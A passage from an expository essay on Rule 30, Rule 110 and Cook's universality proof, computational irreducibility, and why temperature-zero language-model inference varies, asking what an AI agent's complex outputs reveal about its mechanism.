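# Simple deterministic rules, complex behaviour, and what an AI agent's outputs show about its workings

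## The question and the ideas it needs

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together at each step by one fixed rule. An elementary cellular automaton, one of the simplest kinds, is a single row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends on its own present value and those of its two immediate neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so a rule can be written as a table with eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software designer who surveyed them in the 1980s, numbered each table by reading its eight outputs as a binary number. For example, the table with outputs 00011110 is Rule 30, because 00011110 is 30 in binary.

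| Left, centre, right now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre at the next step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) gives the table as a one-line formula: the new value is left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 when at least one of its two values is 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one is.

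Suppose the row begins as a single 1 with endless 0s on both sides. The cell just left of the 1 has the neighbourhood 001, the cell itself has 010 and the cell to its right has 100. The table turns all three into 1, so the next row is 111. Further rounds produce the rows that MathWorld's *Rule 30* lists:

```
step 0        1
step 1       111
step 2      11001
step 3     1101111
step 4    110010001
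```

Rule 30 is a simple rule that produces a complicated pattern. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) recalls assuming at first that such a simple rule must produce a simple pattern. Diagonal stripes form on the left, but most of the rest looks like noise for as long as anyone has run it. The column under the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. Versions of the program Mathematica before 6.0 used Rule 30 to generate random integers.

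If this can come from eight bits, what does complex output from an AI agent show about the agent? People who watch a program write software, argue or bargain tend to infer an elaborate cause from its elaborate behaviour. Cellular automata give a reason to doubt that inference. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram remarked of pictures produced by Rule 110, another eight-entry table, on "just how little trace they ultimately show" of the rule's simplicity. How far this applies to AI agents depends on what "complex" means and what an agent is.

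### State, rule, input

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next. For Rule 30, the state is the whole row. A rule turns the present state into the next one, and an input is anything that enters from outside. Rule 30 has no input after someone chooses the first row. A rule is deterministic when the same state and the same input always lead to the same next state.

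A deterministic system can be unpredictable in practice and show no visible regularity. Rule 30 on a ring of n cells, where the last cell is the neighbour of the first, has only 2ⁿ possible states, so a state must eventually recur, and from then on the history repeats. Wolfram found that, from a single black cell, the repeat length grew roughly as 2 to the power 0.63n on the rings measured. If that growth holds, a ring of 100 cells would take about nine quintillion steps to repeat, so someone watching it for a lifetime would never see it do so.

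A system's *mechanism* is the internal process that produces its outputs. *Emergent* behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that the rule for its parts does not state. The parts may be simple or elaborate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* quotes the modeller Joshua Epstein's phrase for such behaviour, "macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge", and illustrates it with a row of school pupils. Each pupil wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two pupils beside them is wearing one now. If only a pupil in the middle of the row starts with a hat, the hats form a pattern of triangles within triangles over the day, far larger than the part of the row any pupil can see.

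### Three meanings of "complex behaviour"

Scientists have no agreed definition of complexity. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, the philosophers Stein and Raidl (2026) describe disagreement over both which properties make a system complex and how to measure any one of them. They also distinguish complexity from chaos, in which small initial differences grow into large ones. Judging what an output reveals requires separating three meanings of "complex": hard to predict, rich in structure, and able to compute anything.

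Behaviour is hard to predict when an observer who has the output so far still cannot say what comes next. The standard example is Rule 30's centre column. By Wolfram's tally, its first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white. A billion tosses of a fair coin would typically give a gap of some 30,000 between heads and tails, so this gap of about 50,000 is unremarkable. The column does not become periodic within those billion steps, though nobody has proved that it never will. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Condrey has since proved that no column can settle on a constant value if the row starts from a finite, non-empty pattern of 1s, but periods longer than one step have not been ruled out. Saying that the column looks random therefore means only that it has passed the tests tried so far.

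Behaviour is rich in structure when it has many recognisable parts, often at several scales, which persist or affect one another. The pupils' hats follow Rule 90, in which a cell becomes 1 when exactly one neighbour is 1. Its nested triangles have plenty of structure but are easy to predict, because the 1s fall exactly where the entries of Pascal's triangle are odd. Anyone can work out a cell in the millionth row without producing the rows before it. Pure noise is impossible to predict but has almost no structure to describe. Wolfram concedes the same about Rule 30 in *A New Kind of Science*, writing that there is "a certain simplicity to such perfect randomness".

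Appearances can mislead in either direction. Rowland (2006) proved in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* that at every row whose number is a power of two, a piece of the starting row reappears on the right-hand side, and the automaton locally begins again. Rule 30's apparent noise therefore contains nested structure that a casual viewer will miss. What an observer sees depends on both the rule and the starting state. Rule 90, for example, looks noisy when it starts from a random row, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups it with Rule 30 among the rules of seemingly chaotic behaviour.

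A system is *computationally universal* if, for any computation a computer can do, some starting state will make the system do it. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal. The starting state needed for a particular computation may have to be prepared very carefully, so a single run of a universal rule may show no sign of universality.

Observers draw three different conclusions from complex behaviour, and they often shift from one to another. The first is that a large program must produce it, since so much variety has to come from somewhere. The second is that the system plans or has goals. Its steps appear to lead towards an end, so observers infer that something inside represents that end and chooses steps to reach it. The third is that the system has general ability, so they expect one that did several hard things to manage others.

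Rule 30 is a direct counterexample to the inference that unpredictable output requires a large program. Rule 110 is evidence against inferring planning from structure. Its rows contain localised patterns that travel, keep their shape and collide. A viewer could easily describe these patterns as pursuing or avoiding one another, but each cell's next value depends on the current values of three cells, not on any future state. Rule 110 is also universal, but universality is much weaker than general ability. Rule 110 does arithmetic only if someone encodes both the numbers and the procedure in the starting row. These counterexamples don't show that a system with complex outputs has a small mechanism or lacks goals, because large and small mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

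### A language-model agent as a loop

An agent, in the sense used for both toy simulations and AI products, is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions that change what it observes next. Most current AI agents have a language model at their centre, a neural network trained to continue text. The agent runs as a loop:

1. An ordinary program passes the network a text, which contains the instructions, the user's request and everything that has happened so far.
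2. The network computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next.
3. A sampler picks one token according to those probabilities, and the program adds it to the text.
4. If the tokens spell out a call to a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
5. The program returns to the first step, unless the network has produced a marker that ends the run.

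Let x be the text, W the network's learned numbers, and r the next value from a random number generator. The next token is S(f(x; W), r), where f is the network and S the sampler. The state of the whole system consists of the text, the generator's internal state and the state of the environment in which the tools act. W stays constant during the run, so it is part of the rule.

In most software, r, which seems to introduce chance, comes from another deterministic program. That program starts from a number called the seed and produces the same sequence whenever the seed is the same. Mathematica used Rule 30 for this. If the seed is fixed, the arithmetic comes out the same way every time, and the environment responds identically to identical actions, then the loop is deterministic in exactly the sense that Rule 30 is, and two runs from the same text will match token for token.

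### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

A simpler way to remove the randomness is to set the temperature to zero. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the sampler draws a token. At zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, so r drops out of the formula. The same prompt should then give the same answer, but on real services it often does not.

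*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, measured the effect. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

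Computers round most fractional numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. When two candidate tokens have almost equal probabilities, a far smaller discrepancy can change which one is more probable.

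Thinking Machines Lab found that answers to the same request vary mainly because servers process users' requests in batches of varying size. The batch size affects how the software splits up the long sums inside the network, and so the order of addition. Many engineers had blamed the parallel hardware, supposing that thousands of processor cores finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results in that order. But the same matrix multiplication on the same data, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave results identical to the last bit. The server is deterministic given all the requests it receives, but each user knows only their own request and so can't see why the answers vary.

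He and colleagues then rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The new routines are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the approach. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also change the answers. The differences are worst in models that reason at length before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

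The temperature-zero replies in the Feynman experiment differ because one input, the load on the server, varies out of the user's sight. We don't need to suppose that the agent changed its mind or that the mechanism involves real chance. Rule 30, by contrast, looks random although nothing about it is hidden. A small difference spreads in a similar way in both cases. In Rule 30, if two rows differ, the rightmost difference between them moves one cell to the right at every step and never dies out. In the language model, one changed token becomes part of the text from which the network computes all later tokens.

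### A short loop around a very large network

The resemblance has a major limit. A programmer can write the agent loop in a few dozen lines, but one of those lines calls a neural network. The network consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a body of data. Qwen3-235B has about 235 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 470 gigabytes, compared with one byte for Rule 30's table.

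An AI agent is therefore not a minimal rule, and its size doesn't show how much of the network a particular behaviour depends on. Repairing an unfamiliar program may use much more of what the agent learned than repeating a phrase over and over. The agent's mechanism is also much harder to read directly than a cellular automaton's. Rule 30 can be taken in at a glance, but Stein and Raidl point out that even a network's designers, with full access to the training process, may not understand how it learned what it did. Most judgements about agents rest on their outputs, which are much easier to obtain.

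## Proofs that a minimal rule can compute anything

It is hard to predict what a rule will do from its table. But there are only 256 elementary rules, so in the early 1980s Wolfram could run them all and compare the pictures. *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1984) sorted one-dimensional automata into four classes by how they usually behave from a random starting row.

| Class | Usual outcome | Example | What the example's table does |
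|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every cell settles on the same value | Rule 254 | A cell becomes 1 if it or either neighbour is 1 |
| 2 | Separate patterns stay fixed or repeat | Rule 4 | A 1 survives only if both neighbours are 0, and no 0 ever becomes 1 |
| 3 | The row looks like noise | Rule 30 | Left XOR (centre OR right) |
| 4 | Localised patterns travel and collide | Rule 110 | A 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both neighbours are 1 |

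Wolfram assigned rules to classes largely by eye. A class describes the patterns a rule usually produces, which may be a poor guide to what it does from a special starting row. Rule 90, for instance, is in class 3 even though it can produce nested triangles.

In the 1984 paper, Wolfram also guessed that the fourth class is "probably capable of universal computation". A year later he conjectured this of Rule 110 in particular. Matthew Cook worked out a proof while assisting with the research for *A New Kind of Science*. He completed the basic construction in 1994 and published the proof in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

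### A machine that only deletes and appends

Cook invented an intermediate device for the proof, the cyclic tag system. It consists of a string of 1s and 0s and a fixed list of shorter strings, called appendants, which it uses in rotation. Every step is the same:

1. Delete the first symbol of the string.
2. If that symbol was a 1, add the current appendant to the end of the string. If it was a 0, add nothing.
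3. Move on to the next appendant in the list, returning to the first after the last.

The page *Cyclic tag system* on Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, has a small example. The appendants are 011, 10 and 101, and the string starts as a single 1.

| Step | String | Deleted symbol | Current appendant | New string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 011 | 011 |
| 2 | 011 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
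| 3 | 11 | 1 | 101 | 1101 |
| 4 | 1101 | 1 | 011 | 101011 |
| 5 | 101011 | 1 | 10 | 0101110 |
| 6 | 0101110 | 0 | 101 | 101110 |
| 7 | 101110 | 1 | 011 | 01110011 |

The device only removes symbols from one end of its string and adds them to the other, which makes it much easier to build out of colliding patterns than an ordinary computer.

### The same steps as collisions

In Rule 110 the patterns travel over a background that Cook calls the ether. It is the 14-cell block 00010011011111, repeated without end. One application of the rule changes two neighbouring copies of the block like this:

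```
step 0   0001001101111100010011011111
step 1   0011011111000100110111110001
```

The second line contains the same block, starting at the eleventh cell instead of the fifteenth, so the ether has moved four cells to the left. After seven steps it has moved 28 cells, twice the width of the block, so the row looks as it did at the start.

A glider is a small disturbance in the ether that keeps its form over time. The proof uses three kinds. One moves right by two cells every three steps, one moves left by eight cells every thirty steps, and one stays in place.

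Stationary gliders in the middle of the starting row hold the string, written backwards so that its first symbol is at the right-hand end. To their right, left-moving gliders hold the list of appendants, repeated forever, with a cluster of gliders called a leader in front of each appendant. From the far left comes an endless supply of right-moving gliders called ossifiers. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, describe how these parts carry out one step of the cyclic tag system:

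1. A leader hits the first symbol of the string, and the collision destroys the symbol.
2. If the symbol was a 0, the collision produces a glider cluster that wipes out the appendant behind the leader. The next leader then absorbs this cluster.
3. If the symbol was a 1, the collision produces a different cluster, which converts the appendant into "moving data".
4. The moving data passes through the rest of the string and leaves it intact.
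5. On the far side it meets the ossifiers. Each group of four turns four moving gliders into one stationary symbol at the end of the string.

Every collision must happen at the right spacing, or the wrong gliders come out. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) explains why a finite check is enough to guarantee the spacing. Gliders repeat as they move, so only the remainder of a distance matters. The distance is divided by four when a left-moving glider meets the string, and by six when it meets an ossifier. Cook shows that each kind of collision leaves its products at the spacing the next collision needs, so by induction all later collisions also come out correctly.

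The original design of February 1994 failed this test. It used a different collision to make new symbols, and one side of the equation for the spacings was odd and the other even, whatever the lengths of the appendants. The flaw was discovered in the following weeks and fixed by changing the collision.

The spacings also require every appendant's length to be a multiple of six. The small example above therefore needs padding, with five 0s after every symbol and five empty appendants after every appendant. Its three appendants become eighteen, and the padded system does the original computation on every sixth step.

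Richard (2008) gave a second proof of universality, using a formal theory of particles and collisions to avoid much of Cook's combinatorial argument. Cotler and colleagues rebuilt Cook's construction in software and found that it apparently needs an extra kind of leader when there are two empty appendants in a row. They repaired that component by adding the leader, and the theorem still holds.

### From a Turing machine to a string of bits

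The construction so far shows that Rule 110 can run cyclic tag systems. The rest of the proof shows that cyclic tag systems can simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape of symbols. A finite table determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine from a description on the tape. A cyclic tag system that simulates a universal Turing machine can therefore carry out any computation.

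Cook arrived at cyclic tag systems through an older device, the tag system, which at each step deletes a fixed number of letters from the front of a string and appends a new string that depends only on the first letter deleted. In *After 100 Years, Can We Finally Crack Post's Problem of Tag?*, Wolfram recounts Marvin Minsky's 1961 proof that a suitable tag system can do any computation a Turing machine can.

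A Turing machine can be turned into a tag system by treating the tape on each side of the head as the digits of a number and writing each number as a run of identical letters. If the tape to the left reads 101, which is five in binary, the string contains LLLLL. When the head moves one cell, one number doubles and the other halves. A tag system that deletes two letters at a time can halve a run by appending one letter for every two it deletes, and double a run by appending four. The remainder from the halving is the symbol the head has just reached. It shifts where the next pass over the string begins, which affects which letters the system acts on.

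Converting a tag system to a cyclic one is short enough to do by hand. Wolfram Cloud's *Cross-Validation*, a notebook of computer-checked examples, uses a tag system with two letters, here called a and b. At each step, the system deletes the first two letters, then appends ba if the first deleted letter was a, or a if it was b. For example, it turns bab into ba by deleting the initial ba and appending a.

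For the cyclic version, write a as 10 and b as 01. The appendants are 0110 (for ba), 10 (for a) and two empty strings. The string bab becomes 011001, and four steps give

```
011001 → 11001 → 100110 → 00110 → 0110
```

which is ba again. The position of the 1 within the first letter selects the right appendant, and the two empty appendants use up the second letter. A companion notebook, Wolfram Cloud's *Cocke-Minsky Universality Chain*, contains a proof of the general case, checked in the Lean proof language: for an alphabet of k letters, one step of such a tag system takes exactly 2k steps of the cyclic one.

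This route is correct but extremely slow. Fifty binary cells of tape can represent a number above a quadrillion, and the tag system needs that many letters to store it. Cook attributes the problem to how little memory the system has as it works along the string. It can't track which symbols are adjacent, so it can't use ordinary binary notation.

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods got round this in 2006 by replacing the tag system with a "clockwise" Turing machine, whose tape is a circle and whose head moves in only one direction. The cyclic tag system then finds the next symbol on the circle by striking out every second candidate on each round until one is left, so a tape of n symbols needs only about log n rounds.

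Cotler and colleagues give two bounds. Simulating t steps of an ordinary machine takes at most about t² steps of a clockwise one, and simulating t steps of a clockwise machine takes at most about t² log t steps of a cyclic tag system. Combining the two gives roughly t⁴ log t steps. Leaving out constant factors, a thousand-step computation takes about ten trillion steps. If the number of steps had doubled with each step of the original computation, it would have had 302 digits. Rule 110 is still a very slow computer, but its slowdown is now polynomial, which theorists treat as manageable.

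The proof also puts a limit on prediction. When the simulated Turing machine halts, no new appendants join the string, and an ossifier eventually collides with the string, producing the cells 01101001101000. In Cook's construction, these cells appear if and only if the machine halts. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will halt. So even though the rule has only eight entries, no procedure can determine, for every starting row, whether those fourteen cells will ever appear.

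### Where the program is

Cook's proof shows that a universal system can have simple rules. Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110* observes that people expect the rules to be complicated because the universal systems they know are computers. A particular computation must still be specified, and in Rule 110 this is done in the starting row, where the appendants on the right are the program and the string in the middle is the data.

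Even the spacing of the ossifiers on the left depends on the program. In Cook's formula, the plain ether before each group of ossifiers has 76 blocks for every 1 in the appendants, plus 80 for every 0, 60 for every non-empty appendant and 43 for every empty one. A system with only four appendants (111111, empty, 000000, empty) therefore needs 1,142 blocks in each gap. Running a different program means rewriting the row, but the rule's eight entries stay the same.

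Cook explains that a Turing machine can be tiny if it only has to imitate Rule 110. To do the work of a larger machine, however, it needs that machine's table on its tape, translated through all the conversions above, which makes the program much longer.

The second condition is that the patterns on the left and right must repeat forever, and the two patterns differ. An ordinary computer starts with a finite amount of data and blank memory beyond it. Esolang's *Rule 110* notes that nobody has shown Rule 110 to be universal when it starts from a finite pattern like this. Theorists call a system *weakly* universal when it needs an endless repeating background.

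Without some restriction on the starting row, universality would mean very little. Rule 204 leaves every cell as it is. If a programmer worked out the first thousand primes and wrote them into the starting row, Rule 204 would display them at every step, but it would not have found them. Cotler and colleagues call crediting the rule with such work "computational misattribution". To prevent it, they require that the encoder, which prepares the starting row, and the decoder, which reads the result, both be computationally simpler than the computation credited to the rule. They were the first to analyse Cook's construction in this way, and they proved that it meets the requirement. Its encoding and decoding run in polynomial time and use memory proportional to the length of the input.

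The same paper shows that a system able to compute anything may still be unable to host patterns that copy themselves. The researchers designed a one-dimensional automaton that contains universal computers but stops any computer that meets another or enters its territory. They proved that this automaton can't support non-trivial self-replication. It is unknown whether Rule 110 can support it.

Rule 110 is small, but when it sorts a list, the rule explains only a small part of the sorting, because the procedure was encoded in the starting row. An AI agent's starting state likewise includes instructions and files, so its behaviour may depend heavily on what somebody put there. However, a trained network's weights, unlike Rule 110's table, may also contain procedures.

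### Smaller machines and a dispute about set-up

Since 1956, when Claude Shannon raised the question, people have looked for the smallest universal Turing machine. Size is usually measured as the number of states times the number of symbols, which is the number of entries in the machine's transition table. Calude (2011) lists the main results.

| Machine | States | Symbols | Table entries | Kind of universality |
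|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | 7 | 4 | 28 | Standard |
| Neary and Woods | 5 | 5 | 25 | Standard |
| Rogozhin | 4 | 6 | 24 | Standard |
| Watanabe | 4 | 5 | 20 | Weak |
| Wolfram, proof by Cook | 2 | 5 | 10 | Weak |
| Wolfram, proof by Smith | 2 | 3 | 6 | Weak |

The machine with ten entries works by imitating Rule 110, sweeping back and forth over an ever wider stretch of tape and computing one row with each sweep to the right. The last machine has fewer entries than Rule 110 itself:

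| | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Write 1, go right, enter B | Write 2, go left, stay in A | Write 1, go left, stay in A |
| State B | Write 2, go left, enter A | Write 2, go right, stay in B | Write 0, go right, enter A |

In May 2007 Wolfram offered $25,000 for a proof that this machine is or isn't universal. That October, Wolfram's company announced that Alex Smith, a student at the University of Birmingham, had proved that it is. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* outlines the argument. Smith first showed, through a chain of intermediate systems, that the machine can simulate any cyclic tag system for any finite number of steps. He then extended this to computations of unlimited length.

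The second stage was the difficult one because it needs a tape filled with an endless pattern that never repeats. According to Wolfram's *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved*, Smith's first submission in effect needed a separate universal computer to prepare each program. The universality could therefore have come from that computer rather than from the Turing machine. Smith's final version prepares the tape by a process that is not universal.

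Martin Davis, a logician on the prize committee, wrote to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics that, as far as Davis knew, no committee member had passed judgement on the proof. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt argued there that similar reasoning would imply that linear bounded automata, which are Turing machines with tapes of limited length, are universal. Theorists have long known that they aren't. Smith replied that someone would have to restart such an automaton by hand for each longer stretch of computation, whereas the 2,3 machine moves on to the next stretch automatically.

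The disagreement is mainly about what may go on the tape. Older definitions of universality require a finite input and a machine that halts, and the 2,3 machine meets neither condition. It is universal only under a looser definition that allows an infinite, non-repeating pattern on the tape if a sufficiently simple process writes it. Smith (2020) eventually published the proof, *Universality of Wolfram's 2, 3 Turing Machine*, in *Complex Systems*, a journal Wolfram founded.

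The Lean notebook verifies the step from tag systems to cyclic tag systems, but it doesn't settle the matter because it assumes Smith's part of the chain. The ten-entry 2,5 machine was also in question, along with the 2,3 machine. Pratt (2012) joined the argument about it in *Is Wolfram and Cook's (2, 5) Turing machine really universal?*. One participant in that argument wanted a proof that an undergraduate "could work through centuries from now".

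### What nobody has proved about Rule 30

Cook's theorem applies to Rule 110 and to three rules that differ from it only in swapping left with right or 0 with 1, but not to Rule 30. Wolfram expects Rule 30 to be universal too, but sees in it none of the travelling patterns that Cook's method builds with. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) investigates which functions Rule 30 can compute. It shows that the rule always keeps two different inputs distinct, which a computation would need, but the paper's main conjecture remains unproved.

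Rule 110's universality is a theorem, whereas Rule 30's randomness is only an observation. In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about Rule 30's centre column when the row starts with a single 1:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic?
2. Do 0 and 1 occur equally often in it, on average, in the long run?
3. Does computing the nth cell always take an amount of work at least proportional to n?

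All three are still open as of December 2026. *Rule 30: One Black Cell* (2026), a page from an amateur research project on the problem, listed them as unanswered in October, and no solution has appeared since.

The first question has seen the most progress. Rule 30's formula can be rearranged to show that the left cell equals the new cell XOR (centre OR right). Two neighbouring columns therefore determine every column to their left. If both eventually repeated, so would all the others to their left, with the same period and from the same row onwards. But a column far enough to the left is still 0 for at least one whole period after that row, so it would have to stay 0 forever. This is impossible because the left edge of the pattern, which always consists of 1s, eventually reaches that column. Jen's theorem that no two columns can both become periodic uses this idea. The argument doesn't work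 for a single column because the reconstruction needs two neighbouring columns to start.

Condrey points out that the XOR in the formula isn't enough to settle the question. Rule 90 can also be run sideways, yet if it starts from 101, its centre cell stays 0 forever because the two sides mirror each other and cancel. Rule 30's centre cell, starting from the same row, becomes 1 at the third step, so any proof has to use the OR.

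A billion cells without repetition don't prove that a column will never repeat. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour rule whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps, then settles on one value and keeps it for at least a million more. Rule 30 has regular stripes on its left, and the boundary between the stripes and the disorder wanders as it moves away from the centre. Nobody has ruled out a fluctuation large enough to carry the stripes across the centre.

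The data on the second question, whether 0s and 1s are equally frequent in the column, are encouraging. Wolfram found that every one of the 4,194,304 possible blocks of 22 cells appears in the column within the first 59 million steps. For a different starting row, one filled by fair coin tosses, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that every later cell has exactly an even chance of being 1. The lemma behind its proof is false as worded, since a coin toss XORed with itself always gives 0, but the theorem is true. A cell at step t equals the starting cell t places to its left, XORed with something that depends only on starting cells further right. Because that one starting cell is an independent fair toss, the result has an even chance of being 1. This argument doesn't apply to the prize question, where the starting row has a single 1 and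 no random cells.

Answering the third question requires either a shortcut or a proof that none exists. Running Rule 30 for n steps takes on the order of n² cell updates. Rule 150, which replaces Rule 30's OR with a second XOR, has a shortcut. In the column beside its centre, the nth cell is 1 exactly when n, written in binary, ends in an odd number of 0s, so anyone can find the billionth cell by looking at about thirty digits. Wolfram suspects that Rule 30 has no comparable shortcut, which would make it a case of what he calls computational irreducibility. He reports trying to train a neural network to find a shortcut, without success.

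*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out the simplest shortcuts for computing Rule 30's centre column. For Rule 150, a machine with a handful of internal states can compute the column's nth cell by reading the binary digits of n, last digit first. A machine of this type would need at least 8,191 states for Rule 30. The bound comes from a stretch of 131,072 cells, so a larger machine or another kind of shortcut remains possible.

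## How far a limited observer can predict a simple rule

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible when no method finds its later states with much less work than running it step by step. Rule 150 is reducible because a shortcut skips almost all the steps. If Rule 30 is irreducible, someone who knows its rule table still has to compute a million rows to learn what the millionth contains.

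A programmer can speed up the simulation by working out in advance what the middle three of any nine cells become after three steps, storing the 512 answers, and then advancing three steps with each look-up. This cuts the work by a fixed factor, but the work still grows just as fast with the length of the run. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld cite Wolfram's term for such savings, "superficial reducibility".

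Wolfram supposed from numerical experiments that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. There is a firmer argument for Rule 110, which is universal: it can imitate any Turing machine, so a general shortcut for predicting it would speed up every Turing machine too. The time hierarchy theorem limits that speedup, because it shows that some problems a machine can solve in t steps cannot be solved in far fewer by any method.

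How much this proves about Rule 110 depends on how many steps the rule needs to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives a bound of about t³ log t and announces an improvement to t² log t. Both are lower than the t⁴ log t obtained by chaining the general bounds together. Under the improved bound, ignoring logarithms, no method can always predict T steps of Rule 110 in much less than √T steps of work. For large T, √T is far smaller than T, so this limit does not rule out methods much faster than running the rule.

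*Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports Neary and Woods's proof that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. This means that a little computation can turn any problem solvable in polynomial time into a question about a later state of Rule 110. If many processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 dramatically faster than one processor, they could do the same for all those problems. Most theorists doubt that this is possible, though nobody has proved it isn't.

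Both results are about the hardest starting rows, which may be very different from ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson (2002), in *Book Review on A New Kind of Science*, gives an example of running Rule 110 backwards, where the task is to decide whether a given row of n cells has an ancestor t steps earlier that meets some stated condition. There are 2ⁿ possible ancestors, and each leads to exactly one final row, so a final row picked at random has one ancestor on average. A computer can trace the few candidates back and check them in polynomial time for all but a small fraction of final rows, even though Rule 110 is universal.

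### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

In the last chapter of *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram extends these ideas to almost everything and calls the result the Principle of Computational Equivalence. The mathematician Lawrence Gray (2003) found no definitive statement of the principle in the book, so he pieced one together in *A Mathematician Looks at Wolfram's New Kind of Science*. In his version, apart from obviously simple cases, almost everything a system does amounts to "computations of equivalent sophistication", meaning universal computations. His examples include the weather and a bucket of rusting nails.

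If the principle is true, irreducibility must be common. A scientist's brain or computer is at best universal too, so it has no general advantage over the system it is predicting.

The main evidence for the principle of computational equivalence is Rule 110, which is universal although nobody designed it to compute. The 2,3 Turing machine also supports the principle if one accepts a looser definition of universality. Aaronson thinks the principle expresses what theoretical computer scientists already believed, and he mainly questions what it adds.

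Gray considers the evidence for Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence weak. *A New Kind of Science* hardly defines "obviously simple", which makes the principle difficult to test, and Gray calls Wolfram's belief that Rule 30 is universal "sheer wishful thinking". The rules that have been proved universal are also a poor sample, because Cook's proof for Rule 110 needed patterns that travel and collide, and most rules that look like noise show no such patterns.

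Both reviewers also objected that the constructions known at the time slowed computation exponentially. Aaronson used this to challenge Wolfram's inference that simple automata should already pose NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. That inference required the automata to simulate Turing machines efficiently. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the work that showed how to do this. Cook later used Neary and Woods's methods to build a polynomial-time version with tag systems, which Aaronson had identified as the bottleneck.

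Another of Aaronson's doubts has been partly answered. Wolfram had proposed studying hard problems by surveying every small Turing machine, and Aaronson doubted that this could work even for machines with five states and two symbols. Nobody then knew how long such a machine could run from a blank tape before halting. The longest known run was 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, produced a computer-checked proof that this is the maximum.

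Aaronson's complaint that tiny universal machines need elaborate encodings has held up better. He asks whether a very short program can solve a useful problem, such as multiplying matrices, when the data arrive in the usual form. If not, the search for a short program has merely become a search for the right encoding. Cotler and colleagues showed that Rule 110's encoding takes only modest computation, but somebody still has to supply the program. Gray cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made the same point by asking where the software comes from if nature runs on something like Rule 110.

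Gray also argues that universality comes in degrees. A Turing machine has one head, whereas an automaton updates all its cells at once. A stronger kind of universal automaton can imitate every other automaton on the same grid, using only a constant factor more time and space. Gray thinks the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, is probably universal in this stronger sense and Rule 110 probably is not, though Gray had no proof. If so, the two systems are not equivalent in the sense the principle requires.

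An even stronger kind of universal automaton keeps working when cells occasionally change at random. In most known universal automata, a single wrong cell can ruin the computation. Peter Gács proved that automata that resist such errors exist, but the one-dimensional example is very complicated, and its proof is more than 200 pages long. This is a serious problem for the claim that universal computation is everywhere in nature. It matters less for software, because engineers build error correction into the hardware.

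### Undecidable questions and finite machines

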